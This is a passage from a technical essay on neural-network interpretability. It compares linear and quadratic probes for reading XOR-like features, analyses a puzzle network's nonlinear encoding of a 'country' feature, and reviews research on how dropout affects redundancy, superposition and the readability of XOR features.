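where x is the list of activations, W is a symmetric matrix with a weight for every pair of them, w holds the ordinary linear weights and b is a constant. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, show when such a probe is necessary, on the assumption that the activations of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. The best W is then −½(Σ₊⁻¹ − Σ₋⁻¹), where Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariance matrices of the two classes, which describe their spread in every direction. If the classes have the same spread, W is zero and a linear probe is enough. If they have the same average but different spreads,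 only the quadratic part can rank one class above the other.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a more general reason to try quadratic probes after linear ones. They prove that if two models always give the same outputs, their last hidden layers differ, under mild conditions, only by an invertible linear map and a shift. A type of probe that can read a property in one model should therefore be able to read it in the other. Among probe families that are linear in a fixed, finite number of adjustable coefficients, only the polynomials up to some degree meet this condition. Linear probes are the degree-one family, and quadratic probes are the next.

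The proof concerns the last hidden layer. The puzzle's layer comes earlier, and its ReLU ties the activations more closely to particular units, so the argument supports using quadratic probes there but doesn't show that they are the only suitable probes. Probes of increasing polynomial degree do fit the problem, though, because in a layer that holds only the basic features, reading the XOR of two features takes degree two, and reading the parity of n features takes degree n.

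A full quadratic probe on 64 activations has 2,145 coefficients, including the constant. The solver cut this to 45 by keeping only the eight directions along which the activations varied most, and the AUC for country rose to 0.973. The AUC was 0.86 with two directions and levelled off at 0.99 with about twelve.

The fitted matrix W also shows the shape of the code. Any symmetric matrix has perpendicular axes q₁, q₂, … (its eigenvectors), each with a number λ₁, λ₂, … (its eigenvalue), such that

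xᵀWx = λ₁(q₁·x)² + λ₂(q₂·x)² + …

A negative eigenvalue means the score falls as an activation moves away from zero in either direction along that axis. If all the eigenvalues are negative, the "yes" region is a closed ellipsoid, and if one dominates, the region is close to a flat slab. For country, the eigenvalues were −8.47, −2.58, −0.93, −0.83, −0.52, −0.46, −0.07 and 0.70. The axis with the largest eigenvalue in magnitude gave an AUC of 0.944 on its own.

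An XOR of two features on separate axes would instead give a saddle-shaped surface. With both features coded as ±1, their XOR depends on the product ab, which equals ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4. The matrix of this quadratic form has one positive and one negative eigenvalue of equal size. Rescaling the activations doesn't change how many eigenvalues are positive or negative, but it does change their sizes, so testing a single axis by its AUC was a useful check on the eigenvalues.

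To identify the dominant axis, the solver compared it with the linear probes' directions for the other seven features. Its cosine with the food direction was 0.87, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. The next largest were 0.38 for number and 0.33 for sentiment. Two random directions in an eight-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.35 in absolute value, so only food stands out. The solver then dropped the quadratic probe, projected each activation onto the food direction and squared the result. The squared projection predicted country with an AUC of 0.976, with small values meaning "country".

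A quadratic rule separates the classes well because the texts without a country leave the middle of this axis almost empty. The classes can't be simple Gaussians along the axis. For two Gaussians with the same centre and standard deviations of 1 and 3, the best quadratic rule gives an AUC of only 0.80, and an AUC of 0.976 would require one standard deviation to be about 26 times the other.

### One code with three descriptions

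Solvers described the code in three ways: as the size of the projection onto the food axis, as an XOR with food, and as the distance from a centre in a plane. A simplified axis, with round numbers in place of the measured ones, shows how the first two are related. Let z be a text's position on the food axis.

| Text mentions | z | z × sign of food | ReLU(z) | ReLU(−z) | 2 − ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
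| Neither | −3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Only a country | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only a food | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | −1 |

The sign of z gives food, and its size gives country. Now write f for food and c for country, each +1 or −1. The four positions satisfy

z = 2f − fc

The product fc is −1 when exactly one of the two features holds, so it carries the XOR of food and country. The axis is a plain sum of food and this XOR, with no separate country term. "The size of the projection" and "an XOR with food" describe the same code.

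Mentioning a country moves a text along this axis by +2 if the text doesn't mention food and by −2 if it does. The interaction Δ from the previous section is the difference between these two effects, −4, and it leaves country with an average effect of exactly zero. This strong interaction makes a useful feature unreadable, unlike the weak interactions in LLaMA, which made useless XORs readable. Here, z ranks texts by the XOR of food and country with an AUC of 0.75, but by country with an AUC of only 0.5.

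This arrangement of activations is XOR-shaped and compatible with the 63 failed checks on the labels. Those checks tested whether country equals the XOR of two other labels in the data. In this arrangement, country is the XOR of food and a property of the activations, namely whether a text lies to the right or the left among texts with the same answer on food. That property is not one of the eight labels and can be defined only through the code, since it is the XOR of food and country. Any independent pair of labels could share an axis like this, whatever the labels mean.

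The warning in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* does not fully settle how to describe this layer. One could say that the layer represents food and the left-or-right property, and that the nonlinear probe computes country from the two. One could also say that the layer represents country in a nonlinear code. The activations are the same under both descriptions, so no probe score could decide between them. The second is more natural because the left-or-right property has no other meaning and the network's later layers extract country from these activations.

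Another solver trained probes that compressed the 64 activations to one or two numbers and classified the text from those alone. Accuracy was 94.7% with one number and 97.3% with two, which is about the same as the 96.7% from a probe on all 64 activations. So one direction carries most of the code, but adding a second to form a plane roughly halves the errors.

In this plane, country texts form four small clusters around the centre, and the other texts lie farther out. The angle around the centre encodes a text's combination of food and sentiment. From the angle alone, the solver could predict food with 98.3% accuracy and sentiment with 98.0%, but country with only 46.3%. Distance from the centre encodes country, and moving activations inwards or outwards changes the network's answer accordingly.

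A disc projected onto a line becomes a segment in the middle of that line, so the magnitude code on the food axis is largely a projection of the plane's code. The quadratic probe's eigenvalues also fit this explanation. Two unequal negative eigenvalues, such as −8.47 and −2.58, give an elliptical boundary, and the network's own boundary for country in the plane is an ellipse.

The plane was hard to find because it is not the one in which the activations vary most. The two directions of greatest variation gave an AUC of 0.86, since the other features contribute much of that variation. The code also involves more than two units. When the solver penalised a nonlinear probe for every unit it used, the probe still kept seven of the 64, with 96.3% accuracy.

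### Reading the code with two ReLU units

The table's last column shows a complete nonlinear probe for the simplified axis. It is the difference solution from the first section with z in place of a − b. The two ReLU units add up to |z|, and 2 − |z| is positive only for the two country positions. One ReLU unit would be no better than a linear probe. Its output cannot both rise and fall along its direction, so a threshold on it gives a single flat boundary, but separating the country positions takes a boundary on each side of them.

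Two parallel boundaries leave a strip that is open at both ends. Enclosing a region around the centre of a plane takes at least three units, and the puzzle network's next layer mainly uses 16. A quadratic probe can detect the full disc as easily as the strip by adding the square of a second projection.

Whether squaring works depends on where the points sit. If the four points were at 1, 3, 5 and 7 instead, their squares would be 1, 9, 25 and 49, with the country texts still in the middle and an AUC of 0.5. A quadratic probe avoids this problem because its linear term can move the centre, as in (z − 4)² = z² − 8z + 16. Lee and Kondor include lower-degree terms in their quadratic probes so that a probe stays in the same family when the activations shift. They also point out that an invertible linear change of coordinates doesn't change the number of products a quadratic rule needs. The rule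 for the food axis needs one product, z times z, in any such coordinates, though it may involve thousands of products when expanded in terms of individual units.

Multiplying by the sign of food is another way to straighten the code. Since f² = 1, the formula for the axis gives

f × z = 2f² − f²c = 2 − c

which is linear in country. A third solver did this with the real activations. The solver projected them onto the direction that separates country texts from others when food is held fixed, and reversed the sign for texts without food. A linear probe's accuracy on country rose from 43% to 93%. If the signs came from the food labels, the probe received one fact from outside the layer, but this hardly matters because a linear probe can read food from the layer almost perfectly. The remaining errors are about what one would expect from a single direction, given the 94.7% that the compressed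 probe reached with one number.

### How unusual such a large gap is

BlueDot presented its network as an exception to the way most networks represent features, and comparisons of probes on language models suggest that large gaps are uncommon. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) trained linear and two-layer probes on frozen language models to predict which misconception or concept was involved in a maths problem. It scored them by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1, penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and is averaged over the classes. On the smaller dataset, the nonlinear probe was worse in 11 of 12 comparisons and at most 0.012 better in the other, though it may have overfitted because there were only 565 examples. On the larger dataset, with 15,384 examples, it was better in all 12 comparisons, but by at most 0.032. By comparison, the gap for country in the puzzle network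 was 0.5 in AUC.

The puzzle shows that a layer can hold a feature in this form, but not that ordinary training often produces it, because developers can deliberately train networks to have codes like the one for country. The gap between linear and nonlinear probes may also depend on the kind of property. Lee and Kondor probed Pythia language models for whether separate tokens (words or pieces of words) agree. Like an XOR, agreement is a relation between two values. Across models of different sizes, a quadratic probe with a single product had an AUC 17 to 20 percentage points higher than a linear probe's.

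## What dropout does to the hidden code for an XOR

Dropout could make an XOR either easier or harder for a probe to read. The noise it adds during training encourages a network to store information in several units at once, and a probe could combine those units to get a cleaner reading. But this redundancy takes up room, so the network may discard information that its task doesn't need, which includes most XORs.

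### The penalty hidden in the noise

Suppose a layer with activations h₁, …, hₙ feeds a linear output f = w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ + c. The random factor by which dropout multiplies each activation, either 0 or 1/(1 − p), has a mean of 1 and a mean square of 1/(1 − p), so its variance is 1/(1 − p) − 1 = p/(1 − p). Dropout treats each unit independently, so the variances of the units' contributions add up:

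variance of f = p/(1 − p) · Σ wⱼ²hⱼ²

The mean of f stays the same. The expected squared error with dropout is therefore the squared error without it plus this variance.

Baldi and Sadowski (2014), in *The dropout learning algorithm*, derived the mean and variance of a linear unit under dropout, and Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, used the variance to describe dropout as a penalty in linear and logistic regression. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, showed that the same penalty arises with dropout on the last hidden layer of a deep network trained on squared error. (They write the factor as (1 − p)/p because their p is the probability of keeping a unit.) They also trained networks with 1,000 hidden units on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Training with the penalty instead of dropout gave about the same test accuracy,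 over 88%, while training with neither gave 79%. Dropout also has a second effect, which vanishes as the learning rate approaches zero.

Dropout on the last hidden layer penalises each unit's contribution to the output, wⱼhⱼ, while weight decay penalises only the weights. Doubling a unit's activation and halving its outgoing weight therefore leaves the dropout penalty unchanged. A unit with an outgoing weight of zero adds nothing to the penalty, however active it is, so dropout does not directly penalise a network for keeping information that the output does not use.

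If k identical copies replace one unit, each with an outgoing weight of w/k, the output is the same, but the unit's term in the penalty falls from w²h² to k·(w/k)²h² = w²h²/k. Four copies therefore halve the standard deviation of the noise from that unit. Splitting the weight equally minimises the penalty, because the sum of the squares of numbers with a fixed total is smallest when the numbers are equal. *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (2018) reports a related result for linear networks with one hidden layer, in which dropout tends to equalise the size of the hidden units' incoming and outgoing weights.

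### Two XOR solutions under dropout

Networks that compute the same function can have very different penalties. The figures below are an original calculation, not a published result. They come from applying the formula, with p = 0.5, to the two-unit solutions from the first section: the counting solution, ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1), and the difference solution, ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a).

| Input | Counting: contributions | Counting: variance | Difference: contributions | Difference: variance |
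|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Only a | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| Only b | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 and −2 | 8 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The counting solution is fragile when both properties hold, because its correct output of 0 comes from two large contributions that cancel. Dropout doubles any contribution that survives, so the output is 4 a quarter of the time, −4 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.5 means reducing the variance from 8 to 0.25, which takes 32 copies of each unit, or 64 units in all. The difference solution has no noise on this input. Its largest variance on any input is 1, so it reaches the same standard deviation with four copies of each unit, or eight units in all.

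On balanced data, the average penalty is 2.5 for the counting solution and 0.5 for the difference solution. The gap shrinks when the properties are rare. If each holds for 10% of inputs, independently of the other, the averages are 0.26 and 0.18, because only 1% of inputs have both.

A trained network would also adjust its output weights to limit the noise. The following outputs assume fixed hidden units, balanced data, and the output weights and constant that minimize expected squared error. With one copy of each unit, the difference solution outputs 1/3 when the XOR is false and 2/3 when it is true, so a cut-off at 0.5 still gives the right answers. The counting solution outputs 0.54 for neither property, 0.58 for one and 0.31 for both, so it gets "neither" wrong. It needs at least four copies of each unit to get all four inputs right.

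However, dropout does not rule out codes based on the count. Another two-unit solution is

XOR = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) − ReLU(a + b − 1)

Dropout doesn't affect the constant 1, and at most one unit is active for any input. The average penalty is 0.5, the same as for the difference solution. So the penalty discourages large contributions that cancel, but it doesn't favor either of these two codes.

The choice of code affects probes for the separate properties as well as probes for "both properties hold". Each code gives two of the four combinations the same activations. In the difference solution these are "neither" and "both", and in the other two solutions they are "only a" and "only b". So with balanced data, no probe can score above 75% on a or on b. All three codes make the XOR easier to read than it is at the input, but they make the two separate properties harder to read.

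None of this changes how readable the XOR itself is, because each of these networks has to output it. To do that accurately, a network must represent the XOR linearly in its last hidden layer, with or without dropout. Dropout could have a larger effect on XORs that the network doesn't need to output.

### Copies, near-copies and new directions

To explain why dropout produces copies, Zhang and Xu consider two ReLU units that together have to fit a target. The lists o₁ and o₂ contain each unit's contribution on every training example. They have to add up to the target list o*, and dropout's penalty is proportional to |o₁|² + |o₂|². If o₁ has a part at right angles to o*, then o₂ has to cancel it, and both parts add to the penalty. The penalty is smallest when both lists equal o*/2, which makes the units copies of each other on the training examples.

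Condensation is the convergence of units' incoming weights onto a few directions. One experiment used a network with 1,000 hidden units and starting weights that ordinary training barely changed. Adding dropout made the weights condense, but the noise from training on two examples at a time did not. In ResNet-18, a larger image classifier, dropout also reduced the number of distinct directions, where two directions counted as the same if their cosine exceeded 0.95. According to *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024), other theoretical work has found that dropout in networks with one hidden layer acts on average as a nuclear-norm penalty. This penalty adds up the strengths of a matrix's independent directions, so it favours solutions with few of them.

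An exact copy of a hidden unit doesn't let a linear probe read anything new. If three units always have the same activation, any weighted sum of them equals that activation times the sum of the weights. Condensation can make an XOR unreadable to the probe if it replaces different units with copies.

For example, suppose the toy network in *Compressed Computation* kept only two of its four classes of hidden units, one with a weight of 0.1 for both inputs and the other with 0.1 for a and −0.25 for b. Their activations would be (0.05, 0.05) for neither input, (0.15, 0.15) for only a, (0.15, 0) for only b and (0.25, 0) for both. A linear probe could still read a and b from these two numbers, but not their XOR, because the midpoint between "neither" and "both", (0.15, 0.025), lies on the line between "only a" and "only b". Adding more units of either class would not help. This case is hypothetical,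 since nobody has reported training that network with dropout.

Near-copies are different, because a probe can average out their separate errors. If k units carry the same signal, each with noise of variance σ², and the noise in any two of them has correlation ρ, then their average has noise of variance

σ²·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Adding units reduces the noise without limit if ρ = 0, but not at all if ρ = 1, as for exact copies. In an earlier example, a weak interaction between two features left an XOR probe wrong about 11% of the time. Replacing each unit with four would reduce that error rate to 0.6% with independent noise and about 6% with a correlation of 0.5, but leave it at 11% with identical noise. The noise here comes from other features of the input and from errors in what each unit has learned. Dropout adds none, because researchers turn it off before they record the activations.

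Theory suggests that dropout can make such errors more independent. In *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, Mori and Mignacco (2025) studied "student" networks with one hidden layer that learn to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. They derived equations for how the student's weights change when every training step uses a new example and the inputs have very many dimensions. In one case, the teacher had one hidden unit, the student had two, and the training answers contained random errors. Each student unit's weights then had one part that matched the teacher and another that was noise.

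Without dropout, both student units learn from the same examples and pick up similar noise. With a dropout probability of 0.32, they learn together less often, and the correlation between their noise falls. Each unit also matches the teacher less well, since it receives fewer updates. The student's predictions still improve, because the units' errors are less correlated and partly cancel in the output. When the answers contain no random errors, the best dropout probability is close to zero.

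This supports the idea that a probe can benefit from redundancy, but in the same theory, heavy dropout can also stop the student's units from specialising when the student and teacher have the same number of units and the learning rate is small. Each student unit then stays equally aligned with every teacher unit, whereas with little or no dropout each would eventually match a different one. An XOR code needs units that respond differently from one another, so dropout this strong could prevent a network from learning one. Mori and Mignacco did not study XORs, and their networks had smooth activation functions and fixed output weights, so it's unclear how far either result applies to XOR codes.

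Copying is also an inefficient form of redundancy. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (2024) treats dropout as a noisy channel that erases a fraction D of the units at each layer. A dense code without redundancy keeps about (1 − D)^N of its capacity after N such layers, while a code that can correct the erasures at each layer keeps about 1 − D. With D = 0.5 and four layers, the dense code keeps about 6% of its capacity and the error-correcting code about 50%.

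A network could use XORs to recover efficiently from dropped units. If three units hold a, b and their XOR, any two of them determine both a and b, whereas copying takes four units to protect against the loss of any one. Dropout could therefore encourage a network to represent an XOR that its task doesn't need. But recovering a from b and the XOR means computing another XOR, which takes a nonlinear layer, so a linear output could not recover a this way. There is no evidence yet that networks learn such a code, and the condensation experiments suggest that they tend to make plain copies instead.

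### Redundancy and synergy in networks trained on XOR

Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, measured what dropout does to networks trained on XOR. They trained small networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of ten units each, using dropout probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Some networks learned XOR, and others learned COPY, where the network outputs the first input and ignores the second. In a later version with the same title, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024) added checks on networks twice as wide and on several ways of binning activations.

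Their measures use mutual information, I(X; Y), the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. For two units X₁ and X₂ and a target Y, they are:

- redundancy: the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y)
- synergy: I(X₁, X₂; Y) minus the larger of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y)

On balanced data, a and b each give no information about their XOR, but together they give one bit, so their redundancy is 0 bits and their synergy is 1 bit. Two units that both hold the XOR have a redundancy of 1 bit and a synergy of 0. Proca and colleagues measured both quantities for pairs of units in a layer, with the joint activations of the next layer as the target. They averaged over all pairs and divided by the total mutual information to get shares. They found similar results with a second definition of redundancy.

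Dropout increased redundancy in the hidden layers of both the COPY and XOR networks. As dropout increased, the redundancy and synergy of the two inputs fell in the COPY networks but held steady in the XOR networks. Proca and colleagues concluded that dropout encourages a network to remove information irrelevant to its task, perhaps because irrelevant signals can interfere when dropout removes a unit that normally suppresses them.

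Both measures fall for COPY because the first hidden layer loses the second input. If the layer represents a and b in full, each input gives one bit about the layer and the two together give two bits, so redundancy and synergy are each half of the total. If the layer represents only a, both measures are zero. A probe then can't read the XOR of a and b, and its accuracy on balanced data is 50%. The COPY networks are therefore the best evidence that dropout can remove an XOR the task doesn't need, although Proca and colleagues did not train probes on them.

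They also tested how much the trained networks depended on particular units. They calculated each unit's average synergy with the others in its layer, then permanently set units to zero one by one, starting with either the most or the least synergistic. The networks' weights stayed fixed during this test. Removing the most synergistic units did more damage, especially for XOR. After training with dropout, the networks could lose more of their least synergistic units without getting worse. COPY networks could lose over half of their units, even when the most synergistic went first. XOR networks still deteriorated quickly when they lost their most synergistic units.

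Dropout made the networks more redundant but did not make the XOR computation robust. The network needs different kinds of units to combine the two inputs into an XOR. Extra copies of a unit protect against losing some units of that kind, but a layer of ten units has room for few copies.

The measures are less informative about probes than their names suggest. This calculation of redundancy treats two units as redundant if they carry the same amount of information, even if the information is different. If one unit holds a, another holds b and the next layer holds both, the calculated redundancy is one bit, even though the two units are independent. The second definition that Proca and colleagues used gives the same result in this example. Part of the increase in redundancy under dropout could therefore come from units that carry similar amounts of information rather than the same information.

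Mutual information also does not distinguish between linear and nonlinear readouts. In the counting solution, the first unit's activation is 0, 1 or 2, which determines the XOR without the second unit. The synergy of the two units about the XOR is therefore zero, yet a linear probe needs both units to read it. When redundancy or synergy changes, a linear probe's accuracy may rise, fall or stay the same.

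Redundancy also doesn't increase equally in every layer. In *Exploring higher-order neural network node interactions with total correlation*, Kerby, White and Moon (2024) trained ten pairs of digit classifiers at each of two depths. The networks in each pair had the same starting weights, but only one used dropout, at a rate of 0.5. They estimated total correlation on a cluster of test images that were mostly 4s and 9s. Total correlation is the sum of the units' separate entropies minus their joint entropy, and it measures how much information the units share.

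| Network | Hidden layer | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | First | 31.2 | 27.2 |
| | Second | 51.9 | 98.1 |
| Three hidden layers | First | 33.7 | 26.4 |
| | Second | 40.8 | 95.9 |
| | Third | 76.1 | 162.4 |

Dropout roughly doubled the shared information in later layers but slightly reduced it in the first. Kerby and colleagues suggest that the first layer extracts simple features, such as groups of pixels, that gain little from being spread over more units. Proca and colleagues also found that redundancy under dropout grew from layer to layer. If redundancy helps an XOR probe, the benefit should appear mainly in later layers, though by then the network may also have discarded more of the information its task doesn't require.

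### Dropout and superposition

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. Units that respond to many features can produce interactions between those features as a by-product, and these may include XORs the network doesn't need.

One set of experiments tested dropout on tiny autoencoders, networks that compress and then reconstruct their input. With five features and two hidden units, an autoencoder without dropout represents all five features when each is rarely active, arranging their directions in a regular pentagon. With dropout, it never represented all five, and at most placed features in opposite pairs along the axes of the two units. Larger autoencoders, with 20 features and five hidden units, also showed less superposition with dropout when features were rarely active.

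If a feature depends on n units, dropout with rate p leaves all of them in place with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.4, this is 60% for one unit and about 8% for five, so dropout is more likely to disturb a feature that is spread over many units.

Dropout slightly increased superposition in one case, when features were often active and differed in importance, because it caused the autoencoder to represent the less important features weakly. When all features were equally important, dropout only reduced superposition. Dropout of 0.4 also made reconstruction worse, and longer training did not close the gap. This poorer performance does not fully explain the reduction in superposition, because an autoencoder without dropout still had much more superposition when its training stopped at the same level of performance. Dropout of 0.15 had intermediate effects on both superposition and performance.

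These autoencoders only had to reproduce their inputs, so they don't show what happens when a network combines features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, came closer by training networks on parity, which extends XOR to more than two properties. Each network had 16, 32, 64 or 128 hidden units and learned three four-bit parity tasks, with dropout probabilities from 0 to 0.9.

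To estimate how many features a layer used, Bereska and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a larger set of features, few of them active at once. They calculated each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation and then the number of effective features:

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Eight features with equal shares give F = 8, while three with shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 give F ≈ 2.8. As dropout increased, F fell steadily, by up to 50%, and it fell more in narrow networks than in wide ones. Bereska and colleagues propose that redundant copies take up capacity and displace less essential features. They describe the finding as preliminary.

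The networks' accuracy on the parity tasks also fell as dropout increased, so the networks may have needed some of the lost features. We can't tell from F which features disappeared, and Bereska and colleagues did not report how well a probe could read any particular parity. They also assume that features correspond to directions in the activations, so their measure could miss a nonlinear code like the one for country in BlueDot's puzzle.

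### Which prediction fits an XOR

The two predictions apply best to different XORs. If the task requires an XOR, training favors protecting it, so dropout should leave it at least as readable as before unless dropout is strong enough to make the network fail at the task. In earlier layers, where a probe may read the XOR only weakly, combining near-copies with different errors could improve the reading. In the last hidden layer, the reading can't improve much if the network already performs well.

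The evidence leans towards dropout making an XOR harder to read when the task doesn't require that XOR, especially in narrow networks. The COPY networks lost information about an irrelevant input, the parity networks used fewer effective features, and condensation reduces the variety of units that a probe can combine. Duplication was associated with readable XORs in Fabien Roger's random networks, but duplication there also meant fewer distinct features, which dropout doesn't guarantee.

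But the case for this is indirect. The dropout penalty doesn't apply to information that has no effect on the output, so a wide network could keep an unneeded XOR without increasing its loss. An XOR can also depend on units the network uses for other purposes, as in *Compressed Computation*, and dropout may preserve or duplicate those units. A small nonlinear probe should be less sensitive to these effects than a linear one, since it can compute the XOR itself as long as both basic features remain readable.

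No published study appears to have trained otherwise identical networks at several dropout rates and reported how accurately a probe reads an XOR from each. The closest result, from *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025), is for a decoder that uses a network's relational structure to identify which digit an output neuron stands for. The decoder was right about 25% of the time for networks trained without dropout and 75% for networks trained with it, where chance is 10%. The networks classified digits almost equally well with or without dropout. Dropout can therefore greatly change a decoder's accuracy with little effect on how well the network does its task, but this result doesn't show whether dropout makes an XOR easier or harder to read.

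## How strongly trained networks represent XOR features, with and without dropout

Training may leave an XOR feature too weak for a probe to read, even when the XOR would help the network with its task. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found this in networks that could predict their labels from either an XOR or an easier feature. Later experiments required networks to output both kinds of feature, and varied the dropout rate and the optimiser (the rule for turning gradients into weight changes).

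### An XOR in competition with an easier feature

Hermann and Lampinen's inputs were lists of 32 yes/no values. The first 16 contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can compute, and the other 16 contained an XOR. The XOR matched the label in 90% of examples, and the easy feature matched it in 50% (chance) to 100%, depending on the dataset. The networks had hidden layers of 256, 128, 64 and 64 units and trained on 256 examples. Hermann and Lampinen then tested each network on data in which only one of the two features predicted the label, to find out which one it relied on.

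The networks used the XOR when the easy feature was unreliable, but switched to the easy feature before it became as reliable as the XOR. They already preferred the easy feature when it was 80% reliable and the XOR was 90% reliable. Because the two features' errors were independent, an ideal classifier would still have followed the XOR whenever the two disagreed.

An exhaustive search would easily find the XOR in the training data, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the preference. The XOR's half of the input contains 120 pairs of values, and the right pair's XOR agrees with the label in about 230 of the 256 training examples, compared with about 128, give or take 8, for a wrong pair. Gradient descent has more trouble because neither value in the right pair predicts the label on its own. A unit gets a useful signal about the XOR only to the extent that it already responds to both values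 together, while the easy feature gives a signal from the first step. Even before training, probes could read the easy feature with about 75% accuracy but could not read the XOR.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this result. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is gradient descent on small random batches of examples. The proof splits each hidden unit's weights into a part that helps compute the XOR, a part that works against it, a part that reads the shortcut, and a remainder. It then tracks how each part changes during training.

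Hermann and Lampinen also trained probes on the last hidden layer. Linear probes read the easy feature fairly well even when it was useless for the task, but they read the XOR reliably only when the network was using it. Small nonlinear probes with one hidden layer of 64 units, trained on 2,048 examples, did only slightly better than linear probes trained on the same data, and their accuracy on the XOR still fell sharply as the easy feature became more reliable.

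### Whether the XOR was lost or only hard to find

A nonlinear probe needs only two hidden units to compute an XOR from its basic features, so a probe with 64 should succeed if the layer represents both features clearly. The 64-unit probe's failure is evidence that the layer does not represent both clearly. In BlueDot's puzzle, by contrast, a small nonlinear probe read country almost perfectly.

Other probes support this reading. They recovered individual input values with around 80% accuracy, even from the half of the input whose feature was useless. If a probe reads two values with 80% accuracy and independent errors, the XOR of its readings is right when both are right or both are wrong:

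0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

A partial loss of the basic features causes a larger loss of their XOR. The accuracy for the parity of n values is (1 + 0.6ⁿ)/2, which is 80% for one value, 68% for two and 56% for four.

The networks probably still contained information about the XOR, but it was no longer in a form that a small probe could use. The networks used leaky rectifiers, which shrink negative totals instead of setting them to zero, so different inputs almost never produce exactly the same activations. With enough data and numerical precision, a large probe could in principle recover the XOR.

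Even that conclusion assumes that the probe trained well. Hermann and Lampinen did not search for better training settings for these probes. Finding the XOR of two faint values among 64 activations is also hard for gradient descent, for the same reason that the networks had trouble with it. The probes succeeded on networks that did use the XOR, but a linear probe was enough there, so this doesn't show that a nonlinear probe can learn to compute the XOR itself. A better control would give the nonlinear probe activations that certainly contain both values, such as a random linear mixture of the inputs. If it failed on those too, the problem would be the probe. The result also applies only to the last hidden layer, and earlier layers may hold the two values more clearly.

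### Variance explained when the network has to output both features

In that competition, a network could do reasonably well without using the XOR. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, removed this option by training networks to predict an easy and a hard feature through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was the parity of four others, (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2. The two features were independent, and the networks learned both almost perfectly.

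Lampinen and colleagues measured each feature's strength by the variance it explained. Let h be a layer's activations for one input, h̄ their average over all inputs, and ĥ the best linear prediction of h from the feature's value alone. Then

R² = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

They fitted the prediction on one set of inputs and calculated R² on another. A probe works in the opposite direction.

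For a yes/no feature, ĥ is simply the average activation for inputs with the same answer. If the averages for "yes" and "no" are a distance d apart, a share q of inputs have the feature, and V is the total variance, then

R² = q(1 − q)d² / V

A feature can explain little variance because it moves the activations only a short distance, because it is rare, or because the activations vary a lot for other reasons. Lampinen and colleagues found that features present in 10% of the data explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. Frequency alone may account for part of that difference, since q(1 − q), where q is the fraction of the data with the feature, is 0.09 at 10% and 0.25 at 50%.

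In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the parity around 5%. Both features were balanced, so a tenfold gap in variance means the easy feature moved the activations about √10, or 3.2, times as far.

The gap kept developing after the network had learned the easy feature. In one run, accuracy on that feature reached 100% by step 1,000, while the network began to learn the parity only at about step 27,000 and reached 100% at step 43,500. Variance due to the easy feature grew throughout, especially while accuracy on the parity was improving fastest. The units that responded most to the parity at the end were those that had responded most to the easy feature at the start, and most of them still responded more to the easy feature than to the parity.

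In networks that learned four features at once, adding linear features reduced the variance explained by harder ones, while adding hard features increased the variance explained by simpler ones. Adding XORs of two inputs increased the variance explained by simpler features and reduced it for features that were at least as complex.

The size of the gap varies between networks, and it was less than tenfold in image classifiers. Lampinen and colleagues trained these to classify one object and to report whether two other objects had the same colour, texture or shape. With two possible values for each property, "same or different" is an XOR. These relations explained less variance than the basic properties after the last convolutional stage, but the difference had almost disappeared by the last hidden layer.

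### Learning order and the many ways to compute an XOR

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether the easy feature is stronger only because the network learns it first. Training on the easy feature first made little difference, as expected, because networks learn it first anyway. Training on the parity until the network had mastered it, before adding the easy feature, narrowed the gap between the two features but did not close it.

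Another possible cause is that a network can compute an XOR in several ways, which divide the variance differently. The counting and difference solutions from the first section are examples. The table shows an original calculation of how much variance each feature explains in their two-unit hidden layers, on balanced data:

| Hidden layer | a | b | XOR of a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting: ReLU(a + b), ReLU(a + b − 1) | 45% | 45% | 9% |
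| Difference: ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a) | 33% | 33% | 33% |

A linear probe reads the XOR perfectly from either layer, but the XOR explains almost four times as much variance in one as in the other. In a layer that only has to pass on a linear feature, that feature can explain all the variance. When an XOR explains little variance, most of the relevant variance may therefore belong to intermediate steps in computing it.

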